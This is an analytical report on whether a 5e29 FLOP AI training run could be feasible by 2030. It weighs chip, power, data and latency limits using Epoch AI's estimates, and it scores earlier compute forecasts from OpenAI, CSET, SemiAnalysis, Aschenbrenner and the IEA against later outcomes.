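In 2024 Epoch AI combined estimates of wafers, packaging and memory to project how many chips one developer could use for training by 2030. Its median estimate was 100 million H100-equivalents, enough for a run of 9e29 FLOP. The range was 20 million to 400 million, or 1e29 to 5e30 FLOP. The example run would use a little over half the median FLOP estimate and five times the lowest.

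The projection starts by assuming that GPU production will grow 30 to 100% a year. The lower part of this range reflects TSMC's forecast that demand for AI servers would grow 50% a year. Epoch AI assumed that some of that growth would come from higher prices, which left about 35% growth in the number of chips. A similar adjustment reduced AMD's forecast from 70% a year to about 60%. Plans for packaging and memory implied similar rates.

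Epoch AI then checked whether there would be enough logic wafers. It assumed the world was making 100,000 to 330,000 leading-edge wafers a month and that this would grow 5 to 20% a year, for a total of 10 to 37 million by 2030. About a fifth of them would go to data centre GPUs. If all of TSMC's advanced capacity went to GPUs instead, the largest possible training run would rise to between 1e30 and 2e31 FLOP. That range is an upper bound, because reaching it would also require enough packaging and memory for all those dies.

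The last step was to assume that a developer with 10 to 40% of the world's chips could use about 80% of them for training, for two to nine months. The 80% comes from a simple argument that developers should spend similar amounts on training and on serving models over time. If so, most of the chips available at any moment should go to training while training compute is growing fourfold a year.

Under those assumptions, one run would get between 27 million and 109 million of the 340 million H100-equivalents that current packaging plans would allow. The example run uses 36 million, which is within that range. If a run instead gets 5% of the world's chips, a share based on how OpenAI divided its compute in 2025, it has 17 million. In 200 days, those chips could complete about 2.4e29 FLOP, just under half of the target. For the example run to fit within a 5% share, the world would need 720 million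 H100-equivalents by the end of 2029, more than twice what the packaging plans would allow.

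## Which limit comes first, and how uncertain is the answer?

A training run needs chips, electricity and training data all at once, and its chips need time to exchange results. The scarcest of them sets the limit:

largest run = min(power limit, chip limit, data limit, latency limit)

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated all four limits, including latency (the unavoidable delays in processing and communication). It judged that runs of about 2e29 FLOP, 40% of the compute in the example run, would probably be feasible by 2030. Each limit is estimated by multiplying several uncertain numbers, so the ranges around that figure are wide.

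### How errors multiply

The chip limit, for example, is the product of the world's stock of chips, the share that one run gets, peak speed, utilisation and run length. Suppose each of these five could be wrong by a factor of 2 in either direction. If every error went the same way, the result would be off by a factor of 32. Independent errors partly cancel, and the combined uncertainty is

e^(√5 × ln 2) ≈ 4.7

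If each input has an 80% chance of being within a factor of 2 of its estimate, the product has about an 80% chance of being within a factor of 4.7 of its own. For an estimate of 5e29 FLOP, that range is about 1e29 to 2.4e30 FLOP.

In Epoch AI's 2024 chip estimate, most of the uncertainty comes from the least certain input, growth in chip production. If each year's chips are 44% faster than the last, production growth of 30% and 100% a year leads after six years to stocks of computing power that differ about tenfold, or a factor of 3.1 either way from the midpoint. Run length, at two to nine months, is uncertain by a factor of 2.1 either way, and the share of computing power available to one run, at 16 to 40%, by a factor of 1.6. If the three are independent, their combined uncertainty is a factor of 4.2. Removing the uncertainty about the share would only reduce this to 3.9.

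But inputs often aren't independent. Epoch AI's model gave run length a correlation of 0.5 with growth in GPU production, which raises the combined factor from 4.2 to 5.5. The stated reason is that developers will train for longer if chips are scarce. But then slow production growth would go with long runs, so the correlation would be negative, and a correlation of −0.5 lowers the factor to 3.0. If the model used a positive correlation, its ranges are wider than the stated reason supports.

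### Why the smallest limit is usually below the estimates

Suppose two independent limits each have a median of 5e29 FLOP, so each has a 50% chance of being higher than that. A training run of 5e29 FLOP must fit within both limits, so the chance that it is feasible is 25%, although either estimate alone would suggest 50%. With four such limits, the chance is one in sixteen.

If two limits both have a median of 5e29 and each is uncertain by a factor of 4.7 either way, the median of the smaller one is about half of 5e29. With four such limits, the median of the smallest is about 30% of 5e29. This reduction shrinks when the medians are far apart, because the limit with the lowest median is then nearly always the smallest.

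Shared causes weaken the effect too. Both limits exceed their medians a third of the time if their correlation is 0.5, and half the time if they are perfectly correlated. Money is the most obvious shared cause. Investors who expect high returns pay for both chips and power plants, so Epoch AI gave growth in GPU production and growth in data centre power a correlation of 0.5. Epoch AI has also argued that larger projects take longer to complete and have less certain returns, so companies will expand in steps and wait for results before ordering more. That would slow orders for chips, buildings and electricity at the same time. A disruption at TSMC would reduce the supply of both logic dies and packaging.

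If the limits are positively correlated, they are more likely to all be high enough, but also more likely to all fall short.

### The 2024 estimate in full

For a training run spread over several sites, Epoch AI's model uses the lower of the power and bandwidth limits, because the run needs both. The developer could train on a single campus instead, so the model then uses the higher of the single-campus and multi-site results. A single campus would allow 1e28 to 3e29 FLOP, and several sites would allow 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP.

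The table gives the 80% range for each limit. The last column is a rough calculation that treats each range as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

| Limit | Largest run by 2030, in FLOP | Position of the example run (5e29) | Chance that the limit allows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 2e28 to 2e30 | Above the middle | 30% |
| Chips | 1e29 to 5e30 | Slightly below the middle | 60% |
| Data | 6e28 to 2e32 | Below the middle | 73% |
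| Latency | 3e30 to 1e32 | A sixth of the lowest value | Over 99% |

If the four limits were independent, there would be a 13% chance that all of them allow the example run. If they were perfectly correlated, the chance would be 30%, the same as for power alone. For a run of 2e29 FLOP, the two chances are 33% and 50%.

Epoch AI called runs of 2e29 FLOP "likely", which is more confident than these percentages, possibly because the power range is deliberately conservative. The range assumes that supply grows only as fast as utilities and independent analysts forecast, but Epoch AI expected that a developer willing to pay for new power stations could get much more power by planning three to five years ahead.

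### The data limit

Counting chips and gigawatts says nothing about whether there is enough to train on. With 20 training tokens per parameter and six FLOP per parameter per token, a dataset of D tokens supports a run of

FLOP = 6 × D × (D / 20) = 0.3 × D²

Data therefore has to grow only as fast as the square root of compute, so a 1000-fold increase in compute needs about 32 times as much data, or 1.3e15 tokens for the example run.

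Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web held about 5e14 tokens of text in 2024 and would grow by half by 2030. Images and video might add the equivalent of 4e14 tokens, if each image or second of video is worth about 22 tokens. The total of 1.15e15 tokens would support a run of 4e29 FLOP, slightly smaller than the example run. The figure of 22 is a guess within a range of 2 to 290, which is one reason the data limit has the widest range of the four. Models that use only some of their parameters for each token could run out of data sooner, perhaps at a tenth of the compute.

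The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the stock of high-quality public text at only about 1e13 tokens. By the formula, that would support 3e25 FLOP, or 6% of Grok 4's training compute, so developers have clearly found ways around this limit. They can repeat data, accept lower quality, or train a larger model on less data than the rule recommends, which still improves the model but less efficiently.

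Developers can also have models write training data. This works best where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI cites an estimate that the reasoning training of DeepSeek's R1 model turned tens of millions of human-provided tokens into trillions of generated ones. However, generating data takes additional compute. Epoch AI's 2024 study considered a model with N parameters writing data for a successor trained with ten times the compute. The successor has about √10 times as many parameters, so training it takes 6 × √10 × N, or about 19N FLOP per token. Writing each token takes 2N FLOP, or 20N if the smaller model reasons at ten times the usual length to improve quality. With the longer reasoning, writing a token therefore takes about as much compute as training the successor on it. If the example run used only generated data of this kind,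 the developer would need roughly another 5e29 FLOP to produce it.

Synthetic data is limited because errors can build up when models train on other models' output that nobody can check. Epoch AI left synthetic data out of its 2024 range. A year later, it expected human-written public text to run out before 2030, perhaps before 2027, but thought synthetic data, images and video together would be enough to continue the trend.

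### The latency limit

A model processes each batch of data one layer at a time, and it has to finish a batch before it can learn from it and start the next. More chips can speed up the work within a layer, but each step still takes some minimum time. A run therefore can't be shorter than

delay per layer × number of layers × number of batches

Epoch AI estimated a delay of 13.7 microseconds for each of the eight matrix multiplications that a layer needs per batch, or 110 microseconds in total. The estimate assumes that the chips working together are in one server. Communication across a very large cluster raises the total to about 400 microseconds.

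If depth grows with size as it did in earlier models, the example run's 65-trillion-parameter model would have about 470 layers. At 60 million tokens per batch, the run has 21.5 million batches. The unavoidable delays then add up to 13 days if each layer adds 110 microseconds for each batch, or 47 days if it adds 400 microseconds, and both totals fit within 200 days.

Larger batches would reduce the number of steps. Epoch AI's upper figures assume that usable batch sizes grow with model size, which is speculative. If the batch size is fixed at 60 million tokens, the low end of Epoch AI's range falls from 3e30 to 2e30 FLOP, which is still four times the example run.

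### Does power or chip supply run short first?

In 2024 Epoch AI expected power to be the first limit, followed by chips. Aschenbrenner agreed in Situational Awareness, calling power "probably the single biggest constraint" on supply. He pointed out that US electricity generation had grown barely 5% in a decade and that most existing power was already committed under long-term contracts. He argued that buying GPUs might take a year, but securing power, land and permits took much longer. AI chips used less than 10% of TSMC's most advanced production, which left plenty of room to expand. He expected packaging and memory to limit GPU output in the near term, but thought they were comparatively easy to scale.

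Epoch AI's ranking of the limits depended heavily on its forecast that US data centres would have about 30 GW for AI by 2030. Replacing that figure with the 100 GW in Ostrovsky's 2026 estimate would raise the middle of the power range from 2e29 to nearly 7e29 FLOP, about level with the chip range. In December 2025, Epoch AI argued that power was less of a bottleneck than most people thought.

The argument that chips will be the first limit rests on supply data for 2025, when AI chips already took around 90% of high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging. These data are good evidence about what limited chip production that year. They don't show that chips were scarcer than data-center space with power to run them, and they are weak evidence about 2030.

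Opinion was still divided in 2026. Yu's *Power, not chips, is now the binding constraint for AI data centers* (2026) reported from two trade events in Taipei that the concern was whether electricity could arrive on time, rather than whether enough existed. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) argues that the United States has the electricity but struggles to deliver it. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, assumes that electricity is the tightest US constraint, so it isn't separate evidence for that claim.

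The memory shortage was spreading. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, warned that it could be worse in 2027 than in 2026 (Fan, 2026, *Intel CEO warns of 2027 memory crunch and tighter CPU supply*). *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) describes shortages across several industries but also a risk of overcapacity later, which gives memory makers a reason to expand cautiously.

The most detailed recent forecast comes from SemiAnalysis, which sells data on the industry. In *Datacenters 2027*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) expect more than 50 GW of new data centres worldwide in 2027, and think that memory and logic could become the main constraint in 2027 and 2028. They report that the investor Brad Gerstner expected only about 25 GW. Their evidence includes 40 campuses in advanced construction, which are due to add more than 24 GW in total in 2027. Since they track several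 hundred such sites, 25 GW looks too low unless many projects are delayed.

This difference affects which limit comes first. If all 50 GW is facility power for AI, and the chips are as efficient as those at Abilene or Colossus 2, the new sites could run 51 to 66 million H100-equivalents. Planned packaging capacity is enough for about 59 million in 2027, so power and chip supply would nearly match. With 25 GW, the sites could run only about half of those chips.

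Bengio and colleagues expect that, if investment continues, neither energy nor chip production will stop training compute from growing at its current rate before 2030. They estimate that the largest runs of 2030 will need 4 to 16 GW, and they think US construction can support runs of about 10 GW. The upper part of that range therefore exceeds the supply they describe. Under the example run's assumptions, 10 GW is enough for about 3.3e29 FLOP.

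For chips, they compare a possible 100,000-fold increase in compute over GPT-4 with the 10,000-fold increase that the trend implies. The example run is a 25,000-fold increase. The 10,000-fold figure corresponds to growth of about four times a year, but they also cite a rate of five. At that rate, compute would reach nearly 60,000 times GPT-4's by the start of 2030, much closer to the possible 100,000-fold increase.

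This verdict adds little independent support for Epoch AI's because the power requirement matches the range from Epoch AI's study for EPRI, the chip argument uses the same 10 to 40% share as the 2024 study, and an Epoch AI researcher was in the writing group.

### Which assumptions matter most?

The next table shows how much the largest possible run grows when each assumption alone changes from its low value to its high value. These ratios don't depend on the other assumptions, because the inputs are multiplied together.

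| Assumption | Low value | High value | Effect on the largest run | Limit affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world supply used by one run | 5% | 32% | 6.4x | Both |
| World's stock at the end of 2029, in H100-equivalents | 200 million | 756 million | 3.8x | Chips |
| Run length, with a fixed finish date | 2 months | 9 months | 3.0x | Both |
| Number format | 8-bit, with sensitive steps in 16-bit | 4-bit | 2.4x | Both |
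| Energy efficiency relative to the H100 | 2.3x | 5.5x | 2.4x | Power |
| World AI power capacity | 90 GW | 180 GW | 2.0x | Power |
| Utilisation | 28% | 40% | 1.4x | Both |

The share has the largest effect. Its low value comes from how OpenAI divided its compute in 2025, and its high value from a developer that has 40% of the world's chips and uses 80% of them for one run. A company could also change the share more quickly than the other assumptions, by moving chips from serving customers and running experiments to training.

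Extending a training run from two months to nine would multiply its compute by 4.5 if the number of chips stayed the same. But the table assumes that the world's stock of chips doubles every year, so the nine-month run has a third fewer chips than the two-month one.

For power, the low estimate of capacity follows the IEA's growth rate. The high estimate starts with the 30 GW that existed at the end of 2025 and adds 50 GW a year from 2027 to 2029. The low estimate of efficiency is Colossus 2's level in 2026. The high estimate assumes that efficiency improves 40% a year from that level and that the developer's average chip is a year behind the newest.

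Whether power or chips run short first depends only on the number of chips, the gigawatts available and the chips' efficiency. The other four of the seven assumptions affect both limits equally. If factories make the 340 million H100-equivalents that packaging plans allow, and those chips are on average four times as efficient as the H100, running them all takes about 145 GW. That is within the table's range of 90 to 180 GW, so we can't tell from the data which limit comes first.

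If every input is set to the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, the chip limit is about 5e29 FLOP and the power limit is about 3e29 FLOP. If the errors in the inputs are independent, the chip limit is uncertain by a factor of 3.9 either way and the power limit by a factor of 3.7. The two limits tend to be high or low together because they share many inputs, and the smaller of them is typically just under 3e29 FLOP, a little over half of the example run.

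Better information about the share would narrow these ranges the most. Knowing the share exactly would reduce the uncertainty in the chip limit from a factor of 3.9 to 2.7, while knowing the utilisation exactly would reduce it only to 3.8.

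## How accurate have earlier checks been?

Forecasters have compared the growth of training compute with supplies of chips, money and electricity since at least 2018, so some of their results can now be checked against what happened. Critics correctly predicted in 2022 that the growth rate measured in 2018 couldn't last, but they didn't expect compute to keep growing about fivefold a year afterwards. Forecasts from 2024 were about right on the largest data centre of 2026 and too low on spending and electricity.

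### The 3.4-month doubling

OpenAI's 2018 analysis "AI and Compute" started this debate. It found that the compute used to train well-known AI systems had risen 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image classifier of 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program of 2017. That meant doubling every 3.4 months, or growing more than tenfold a year. Where a paper gave enough detail, OpenAI counted the operations directly. Otherwise it multiplied the number of GPUs by their peak speed, the training time and an assumed utilisation of about 33%. The two methods differed by 7% for AlexNet, and OpenAI aimed for overall accuracy within a factor of 2 to 3.

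OpenAI thought it would be a mistake to be confident that this growth would stop soon, though it didn't promise that it would continue. The largest training runs used hardware costing only a few million dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware of all kinds. Most AI chips were running finished models, so companies could also move some of them to training.

Growth slowed almost at once. AlphaGo Zero used about 1.5e23 FLOP by OpenAI's figures, and GPT-3 used only twice as much two and a half years later. Doubling every 3.4 months would have raised training compute more than 500-fold in that time. Growth then recovered, but to a lower rate. Epoch AI found in 2022 that compute had doubled about every six months since deep learning took off, or grown about fourfold a year. Its current figure for frontier language models since 2020 is fivefold a year.

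The error probably arose because OpenAI measured a period of catching up. Most results from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight GPUs, and by 2016 large ones used 10 to 100. OpenAI attributed most of the growth to researchers learning to use more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. Multiplying the number of chips is cheap when going from eight to a thousand, but becomes expensive when repeated a few more times.

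### Why critics expected the trend to break

Within two months of OpenAI's analysis, Carey (2018) asked in *Interpreting AI compute trends* how long such growth could last. Lohn and Musser (2022) gave the fullest answer in *AI and Compute*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They named cost, the supply of chips, and the difficulty of coordinating thousands of processors as limits, but didn't treat electricity as one.

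Their cost estimate used the petaflop/s-day, which is 1e15 operations a second for one day, or 8.64e19 FLOP. Google charged about $450 for that much work on its TPU v3 chips, assuming they ran at full speed. The trend implied a model of just over 1 million petaflop/s-days by the end of 2021, at a cost of more than $450 million. If prices stayed the same, the cost would pass that of the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) in May 2023, and it would pass US GDP in June 2026. If compute per dollar doubled every two years, the cost would pass US GDP only 11 months later.

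For chips, Lohn and Musser estimated that 35 million accelerators reached data centres each year and lasted three years. They credited each with 1.63e14 FLOP/s, so the most that a single run could use was

105 million chips × 1.63e14 FLOP/s × 3 years = 1.6e30 FLOP

The trend would have reached that total in December 2025.

Lohn and Musser were right that the pace couldn't last. If the trend had continued from the end of 2021, it would have reached 5e29 FLOP, the size of the example run, in mid-2025. Grok 4, which xAI released at that time, used a thousandth as much.

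Lohn and Musser's estimate of supply was much less accurate. Thirty-five million chips at that speed equal about 14 million H100s running at 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers, roughly what the world bought four years later, in 2025. They had assumed that data centres received 37% of Nvidia's GPUs because they provided 37% of its revenue, although data centre chips cost far more than gaming chips. They said their count was probably too high but that the error hardly mattered. On a trend this steep, a tenfold error in supply changes the date by less than a year.

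Today's checks don't have that protection. At recent growth rates, the largest run's share of the world's chips only doubles each year, so a tenfold error in the estimated stock of chips moves the date by 3.3 years. Good supply data therefore matters much more now than it did in 2022.

Lohn and Musser were also wrong about what would follow the break. They expected compute to grow more modestly and progress to depend on better algorithms and specialised applications, but developers increased training compute nearly 1600-fold between GPT-3 and Grok 4. The largest model in their analysis, a hypothetical one with 100 trillion parameters, would occupy 83,000 GPUs for a year and cost over $2 billion, which they considered well within a nation-state's budget. Training it would take about 4.3e26 FLOP, and xAI, a private company founded in 2023, exceeded that within four years.

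The coordination problem also proved solvable. Megatron-Turing NLG, one of the largest models of 2021, used 4,480 GPUs, and some experts doubted that developers could go much further with models of that type. Less than three years later, Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 faster GPUs.

### Two errors in opposite directions

In early 2024 Elon Musk told a conference that the AI compute coming online seemed to be growing tenfold every six months. Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024), in *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma*, checked this for SemiAnalysis against the supply of packaging, memory and servers. They found growth of 50 to 60% a quarter since the start of 2023, or about 2.3- to 2.6-fold every six months. Packaging and memory supply weren't growing fast enough to support Musk's figure.

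Growth of 50 to 60% a quarter compounds to a factor of 5 to 6.6 over a year, which agrees with Epoch AI's later estimate of sixfold growth in 2023. In the next two years, growth fell to about 2.5-fold a year, so extending the 2023 rate through 2025 would have overestimated computing power by a factor of four to seven.

In the same article, SemiAnalysis criticised the IEA for the opposite mistake. The agency's *Electricity 2024* report had forecast that AI data centres would use 90 TWh of electricity in 2026. SemiAnalysis converted this into about 10 GW of IT power, or 7.3 million H100s, and expected demand to pass that level by early 2025. Chip sales suggest that it did, as companies had bought about 7 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2024, which need roughly 10 GW at 1,421 W each.

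The conversion assumes that the equipment runs at full power all year, which makes the IEA's number look somewhat worse than it was. If the equipment drew 60 to 80% of full power on average, using 90 TWh would take 13 to 17 GW of capacity.

The IEA's newer figures leave no doubt that its forecast was too low. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* gives 485 TWh for all data centres in 2025 and projects 950 TWh in 2030. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, a set of IEA slides, shows use by AI-optimised data centres tripling over those years and use by conventional ones rising 40%. If A is the AI part in 2025 and C the conventional part,

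A + C = 485

3A + 1.4C = 950

which gives about 169 TWh for AI in 2025. The growth factors are rounded, so the true value could be anywhere from about 150 to 190 TWh.

AI data centres therefore used nearly twice the forecast amount a year early. The IEA reports that their consumption rose 50% in 2025, which implies about 113 TWh in 2024. On these figures, AI had already passed the 2026 forecast in 2024, the year the IEA published it, although the agency may have defined "AI" differently in the two reports. If consumption grew another 25 to 50% in 2026, it would reach 210 to 255 TWh, or 2.3 to 2.8 times the forecast.

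The agency's forecast for data centres as a whole may have been better. Open Legal Blog Archive's *The IEA Electricity 2024* (2024) reproduces a passage estimating that data centres, cryptocurrencies and AI used 460 TWh in 2022 and that this could double towards 2026. The Energy Institute's figure for 2025, which also includes cryptocurrency, is 788 TWh. Another year of 17% growth would bring it to about 920 TWh, double the 2022 estimate. The IEA's own figure for 2025, 485 TWh, is much lower and isn't directly comparable.

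Other forecasts were far too high. Patel and colleagues describe a worst case of 7,933 TWh by 2030, or 24% of the world's electricity. That is more than eight times what the IEA now projects. Commentators had taken the figure from papers written before AI accelerators were widespread. SemiAnalysis instead counted individual buildings and chip shipments, and expected AI to use about 40 GW of IT power by 2026. Epoch AI's estimate of 30 GW at the end of 2025 is consistent with that.

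### Aschenbrenner's figures for 2026

Leopold Aschenbrenner's June 2024 essay in Situational Awareness has two tables of forecasts, one for the largest training cluster and one for the whole industry. He called both back-of-the-envelope calculations. The first extends a trend of about 3.2-fold annual growth in training compute, and the second assumes that worldwide investment doubles every year. These are his rows for about 2026.

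| Quantity | Forecast | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest cluster, computing power | About 1 million H100-equivalents | 1.5 million |
| Largest cluster, power | About 1 GW | 1.04 GW of IT power |
| Largest cluster, cost | Tens of billions of dollars | Perhaps $36–47 billion |
| World AI investment per year | About $500 billion | Approaching $1 trillion |
| Accelerators shipped per year | Tens of millions of H100-equivalents | About 29 million |
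| AI power as a share of US electricity production | 5% | 5–6% |
| AI chips as a share of 2024 leading-edge wafer capacity | About 25% | 15–23% |

The first two rows are close. Epoch AI measured the largest site at 490,000 H100-equivalents in February 2026 and 760,000 in late May, so the largest site passed a million in the second half of the year. The record has grown about 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, almost exactly his rate.

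The cost in the table is an estimate for Colossus 2. Its 1.5 million H100-equivalents equal about 590,000 B200-generation GPUs, worth $18 billion to $24 billion at $30,000 to $40,000 each. Aschenbrenner assumed that GPUs make up about half the cost of a cluster, so the table's range is double the cost of the chips.

Aschenbrenner's clearest error was on investment. Epoch AI describes AI capital spending in 2026 as approaching $1 trillion a year, a level he expected in 2027. His forecast of the number of chips was better, partly because "tens of millions" is a broad range. Like his table, the power comparison measures AI's worldwide electricity use, from the IEA's figures above, against US production alone.

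The 25% in the wafer forecast is a share of TSMC's 2024 capacity, which he put at 400,000 wafers a month. At about 41 H100-equivalents per wafer, the chips of 2026 need roughly 0.7 million logic wafers, which is 15% of his total for the year, or 23% if the older 7 nm process is excluded. AI's share of actual 2026 production differs because TSMC has expanded since, and AI's share of a single process can be much higher. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* reports a SemiAnalysis forecast that AI accelerators could take 86% of the 3 nm process by 2027.

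Training runs have grown less than the clusters. Aschenbrenner's row for 2026 is 100 times the GPT-4 level, so a matching run would use 2e27 FLOP. The largest estimate for a known model is 9.4e26 FLOP, for GPT-6 Astra, and Nesov's guess for the largest run of 2026 is 1.3e27. Hardware wasn't the obstacle, since Colossus 2 could complete 2e27 FLOP in under three weeks at 40% utilisation with 8-bit numbers. In 100 days it could complete about 1e28, 11 times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

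Companies use large sites for more than one job. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding-tool company Cursor as users of Colossus 2. Aschenbrenner noted the same pattern in 2024, when Meta had only about 45,000 of its planned 350,000 H100s in its largest training clusters. A correct forecast of the largest site is therefore weak evidence of the size of the largest training run, and someone who compared Aschenbrenner's table with actual training compute would judge its forecasts too high.

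The power figure in the next row of Aschenbrenner's table is already in doubt. He projected a cluster of about 10 million H100-equivalents using 10 GW in about 2028. At the current growth rate, the largest site would reach 10 million H100-equivalents in summer 2028, but the largest site planned for completion that year has only 2.3 GW of IT power. Aschenbrenner assumed a fixed 1 kW per H100-equivalent, which left out improvements in efficiency.

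### Epoch AI's 2024 assumptions

Epoch AI's feasibility study, published two months after Aschenbrenner's essay, is the easiest of these checks to score because it gives a rate for almost every input. It is too early to judge its conclusion that training runs of 2e29 FLOP would be feasible by 2030.

| Input | Assumed in 2024 | Evidence since |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of the largest run | 4x a year | On trend in mid-2025, apparently behind in 2026 |
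| GPU production | 30–100% a year | Roughly 60–75% a year |
| Packaging capacity | Similar to GPU production | 87% in 2025; 29–100% in 2026 |
| Leading-edge wafer production | 5–20% a year | About 50% in 2025 |
| US power capacity for AI | 47% a year, from 3 GW in 2023 | Roughly 20 GW by the end of 2025 |
| Energy efficiency of chips | 28% a year | 27% a year from the H100 to the B200 |
| Length of training runs | 20% a year | 40% a year since 2020 |

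Fourfold annual growth from GPT-4's 2e25 FLOP in March 2023 gives 5e26 FLOP in July 2025, which matches Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. The same growth rate gives 2.6e27 FLOP by September 2026, nearly three times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra, although larger undisclosed runs may exist. Even from GPT-6 Astra's level, growth of 3.5 times a year would reach 2e29 FLOP by the end of 2030.

The range for chip production has held up well. The computing power of chips sold has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If each year's chips were 44 to 58% faster than the last, the number of chips grew 58 to 74% a year, a little above the middle of the range. The midpoints of Epoch AI's estimates of packaging capacity rose by about 160% in 2024 and 87% in 2025. The 2024 rise was well outside the range, but TSMC was already most of the way through that expansion when the study appeared. Forecasts for 2026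 imply growth of 29 to 100%, and the later forecasts are near the top.

In 2025, wafer production grew much faster than assumed, though some of the growth came from fabs returning to full use. The faster growth had little effect on the result, because packaging and memory limited chip production that year.

The largest error was in electricity. Epoch AI began with 3 GW of AI capacity in North America at the end of 2023, a figure from SemiAnalysis. Growing at 47% a year, that capacity would have reached 6.5 GW by the end of 2025. The world had about 30 GW by then. If the United States had its usual 70% or so of the chips, it had roughly 20 GW, three times the projection. US capacity may already have passed the 30 GW expected for 2030.

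Sources disagree about the reason. According to the IEA, AI electricity use grew 50% in 2025, close to the assumed 47%, which suggests that the starting figure was too low. Chip sales suggest that AI power capacity more than doubled that year, which would mean the assumed growth rate was also too low. Epoch AI had calculated AI's capacity by subtracting other data centre uses from the total, and expected those uses to grow at least 8% a year. By the IEA's figures, they grew only about 5% worldwide in 2025.

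Run length was also growing faster than assumed. Epoch AI later estimated that it grew 1.4-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 1.5. This doesn't raise the estimate for 2030 by much, because the study already allowed runs of up to nine months and developers have little reason to train for longer.

### Recurring errors

Several of these forecasts didn't account for suppliers responding to demand. Lohn and Musser assumed that chip deliveries would stay at 35 million a year. If they had assumed 2.5-fold annual growth, the trend would have exhausted the world's chips in mid-2028 instead of December 2025. In its study, Epoch AI based its power estimate on the growth plans of utilities and analysts, who hadn't yet seen most of the orders that arrived in 2025.

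Suppliers also underestimate demand. Aschenbrenner complained in 2024 that TSMC expected AI demand to grow "only" 50% a year. According to The Decoder, SemiAnalysis found in 2026 that TSMC had underestimated demand and that its wafer capacity was growing too slowly. When TSMC makes this error, it orders too few machines, and the resulting shortage can last for years. A low estimate of supply based on manufacturers' plans is therefore more reliable for the next two years than for the two after that.

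Extending short trends has caused errors in the other direction. OpenAI had about five years of data, and the sixfold growth in chip sales lasted about one year. Some trends used today are no longer than these. The largest site's computing power has doubled every seven months only since August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that computing power per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023, but that average combines a nearly flat period up to mid-2024 with a rough doubling as Blackwell chips replaced older ones. A forecaster who measured only one of those periods would have concluded either that progress had stopped or that it was twice as fast as the average.

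Announced projects are another source of overestimates. In 2024 Amazon bought a data centre campus next to a nuclear power station, with a planned capacity of about 1,000 MW. Patel and colleagues noted that only its first building, with 48 MW, was likely to open soon. Aschenbrenner mentioned rumours of a cluster of 1.4 million H100-equivalents in Kuwait, about the size of the largest site of 2026. Epoch AI's list of large sites has no entry for Kuwait. It includes eight sites in OpenAI's Stargate programme, but only Abilene had working chips when Epoch AI last checked them, between November 2025 and May 2026.

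On-site gas power gives an idea of how large the discount should be. Kauf counts 47 GW of on-site gas projects for US data centres. The IEA reports that about a fifth of the projects it tracks by satellite have started clearing land or building, and it expects 15 to 27 GW to be powering data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. That is 32 to 57% of Kauf's US total, so it would also be a mistake to leave out all unfinished projects.

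These cases are too few to justify a numerical correction to the estimates for the example run. The three 2024 forecasts that missed most clearly (the IEA's on AI electricity, Aschenbrenner's on investment and Epoch AI's on US power) were all too low. If forecasters were equally likely to err in either direction, three independent misses would all fall on the same side a quarter of the time. A single investment boom drove all three outcomes, and Aschenbrenner and Epoch AI both used data from SemiAnalysis, so these misses weren't independent.

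Investment has only risen since the 2024 forecasts were made, which favours the highest estimates. None of those forecasts has yet been tested in a period when money was hard to raise. The IEA says data centres now cost too much for companies to fund from their own balance sheets, so the pace of construction will depend on capital markets and on the returns investors expect.

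## What do these checks say about future demand?

Nobody can buy more chips than factories make, so a supply check can show that a demand forecast is too high, but not that anyone will buy as many chips as factories can make. At 2026 prices, the data centres for the example run would cost nearly $500 billion, several times the revenue of any AI developer that year.

### Could be built and will be bought

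The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* examines the goal of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to create a factory that produces a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week, or 52 GW a year. If someone forecast that one company would buy this much in 2027, we could reject the forecast without knowing the company's finances, because the company would need nearly all of the world's new AI chips. TSMC plans enough packaging capacity that year for about 59 million H100-equivalents, which would draw 45 to 58 GW at the efficiency of Colossus 2 or Abilene.

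Passing the check is much less informative than failing it. In the early 2000s, US electricity demand seemed about to soar, so GE, Siemens and other gas turbine makers greatly expanded their factories. A supply check would have shown enough turbines for the expected power plants. Then demand collapsed, and the unused capacity almost bankrupted the manufacturers. In a milder example from AI, no known training run has used even a tenth of the compute that Colossus 2 could provide in 100 days.

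The chance that a training run takes place is the chance that industry could supply it, multiplied by the chance that a developer would then pay for it. If these are 50% and 20%, the result is 10%. Better supply data might raise the 50% to 90%, and the result to 18%. Even if industry could certainly supply the run, the result would be only 20%.

A low supply figure can mislead too, because manufacturers build for the orders they expect. According to the podcast's article, the three largest turbine makers expect to earn $100 billion from about 100 GW of gas turbines over five years, and together they invest about $5 billion a year. If AI companies paid double for those turbines, the extra $100 billion would cover 20 years of that investment. They could afford to, because power generation is only about 7% of a data centre's cost. Treating 100 GW as a fixed limit would therefore wrongly rule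 out any forecast that needed more.

Higher prices take time to increase supply, though. At normal profit margins, a new turbine or transformer factory pays off only if demand lasts for 10 to 30 years, and the owners have seen demand collapse before. The article estimates that if cloud companies plan for spending to grow 30% a year and then want 40%, they will be 20 GW short in 2030.

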